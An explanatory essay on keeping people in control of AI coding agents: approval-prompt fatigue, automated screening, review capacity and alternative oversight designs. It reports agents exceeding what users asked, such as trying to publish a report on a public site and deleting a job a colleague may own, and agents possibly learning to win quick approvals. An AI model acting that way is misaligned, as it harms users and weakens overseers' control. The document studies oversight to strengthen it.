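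Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex, but an approval rate alone can't show that. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

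The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

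About 17% of the testers refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, but it could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because those who clicked fastest would have got there soonest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. The early figure may be more discouraging for designers, because if people approve five out of six dangerous commands while they are fresh, showing them the same prompt less often won't make it a safeguard.

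Adding the testers' judgment to the automated check would hardly have helped. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

These testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing real could break. Each saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more alert after a mistake. Also, a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in the experiment.

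The experiment also did not test cognitive forcing, since people can click an approval prompt without reading the command. The testers were not asked what the command would delete or required to predict its effect before continuing. Their poor results are evidence against interruption as a safeguard, but do not show how they would have done with a question they had to think about.

Anthropic's other comparisons come from ordinary use. Its safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Among business customers, people who used auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

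These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the more productive developers may simply have been more eager to try it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference at one company, where early adopters of AI coding tools had been producing far more pull requests than their colleagues even before adopting them. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the prompts reduced output.

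### When reviewers can't keep up

A company could drop approval prompts and rely on people to review the finished work, but the number of reviewers may not keep pace with output. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached that goal. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

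Automated reviews replaced much of the human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of where human attention went. The number of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer rose about 1.7-fold, hardly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number without one rose about fourfold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and a compulsory question on every pull request would take up some of it.

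The reduction in review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, some of which take longer to appear, so the results may not mean that much of the earlier review was unnecessary. They recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

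### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a more basic problem than a shortage of reviewers is that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does most of the work, a person has less practice and less knowledge of what is going on, but still has to step in for the rare, difficult cases that require both. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Agents add to the difficulty because the person who has to judge whether each step is safe usually also wants the work done.

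Tired overseers might also make the agents worse. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval of a fluent summary counts as a success, and the agent may learn to write more summaries that get approved quickly. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not shown it happening.

They want developers to group related actions so that a person can judge them together, and to build in questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on. They want employers to rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop targets that reward sheer output. Where possible, they say, the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval.

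One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while the task is running. This difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but doesn't show that people get permanently worse at supervising them. The decline over 50 prompts in the tester experiment could be due to boredom, which a break might cure. The evidence on lasting loss of skill is mixed.

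Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that a stream of approval prompts produces fatigue, and both favour some automated checks. But Anthropic hands most of the judging to software, while Mitchell and colleagues would use software for checks that "do not require judgement" and redesign the rest of the work around the person. The tester experiment compared software only with the kind of prompt both sides criticise, so it doesn't show which approach is better. A fairer test would give people a few important decisions, enough context to make them, and some responsibility for the result.

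### What to ask people to decide

A team that wants to keep people involved has several options besides approval of each action, and can combine them.

| Design | What the person decides | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Whether to allow actions outside agreed limits | Harm within the limits |
| Plan review | Whether the approach is right, before work starts | Steps the agent improvises later |
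| Automated screening | What to do when the software can't settle a case | Dangerous actions the software allows |
| Review of irreversible actions | Whether one particular action should happen | Damage nobody expected to be permanent |
| Clarifying questions | What they want from the task | Errors in the finished work |

The easiest prompts to remove are those for actions that people can undo. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that commands, web requests and changes outside the project go through an automated check. Mitchell and colleagues' grouped review avoids more interruptions by showing a person all the changes from a finished piece of work at once. This suits edits but not emails, which the agent would already have sent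 by the time of the review.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may be more willing to challenge a plan than an action, but a plan also contains more decisions to object to. If a plan had 16 steps and people independently objected to 3% of them, they would reject about 39% of plans without being any more careful about each step. They may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and the figures don't measure how many bad plans they approved.

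Even so, one decision about a plan takes less attention than 16 about actions, and changing a plan is cheaper than undoing work. A team might also want to ask a question about the plan, though Ghosh and colleagues' experiment gives little assurance that this beats a simple "Proceed" button. The larger gap is in what happens after approval. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer could have approved the original plan with great care and never seen that step. (The automated check blocked it.)

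Automated screening applies to every risky step, including improvised ones. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the screening on 10,000 actions from employees' real work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people sometimes catch an agent going too far.

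Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous. At the testers' rate, people approving each action would stop one or two of the dangerous ones. At the rates for the earlier check, software would stop about eight and wrongly block 40 safe ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see a dangerous one about one time in six, instead of one in a thousand. Most blocked actions don't need a person, because Claude can usually find a safer way to do the same thing. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

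The mistakes Anthropic found in its check suggest that human attention is better spent clarifying requests than giving general approval. In most of the misses it examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. In another incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Only the user knows what they meant, and they could settle such a case in seconds. A designer could therefore have the agent ask before any destructive action that the request doesn't name, though this would bring back some prompts.

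Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on), and says auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of such changes. The tester experiment suggests that an ordinary approval prompt is a poor way to carry out that advice. A forcing function makes most sense for these changes because they are few and mistakes can be permanent. A developer who answers 100 routine prompts a day at six seconds each spends ten minutes on them, which is enough time to review two changes to a live database for five minutes each.

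For those two changes, the interface could ask the developer to enter the database's name and the time of its last backup, taken from a source other than the agent's message. It should also show the original request and what the agent has changed since, because the developer may not have looked at the task for hours. A second person could approve the changes that would do the most damage if they were wrong. Researchers have not yet tested this combination with agents, so a team should try it with planted errors on a copy of the system.

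Clarifying questions take a person's time at the start, when they are still at the keyboard and the agent has no work to delay. They can also prevent misunderstandings such as the one about the job. However, they may make people less careful with the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by offering a two-week timeline when the deadline was one week.

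People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for people who got no questions. They accepted more of the faulty responses unchanged (52% compared with 39%) but also more of the correct ones (76% compared with 61%), so the questions made people more accepting in general and no better at telling good responses from bad. Some of the extra acceptance may be legitimate. The software picked among the possible preferences at random for people who got no questions, so they may have rejected some responses only because they wanted something else.

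That explanation fits another result less well. After answering the chatbot's questions, people correctly described an error 23% of the time when it was in a part of the response that a question had covered, and 37% of the time when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the chatbot had got those parts right because it had asked about them. Zheng and colleagues didn't study agents doing long tasks, but a team whose agent asks questions first should have someone compare the finished work with the original requirements, including the points the agent asked about.
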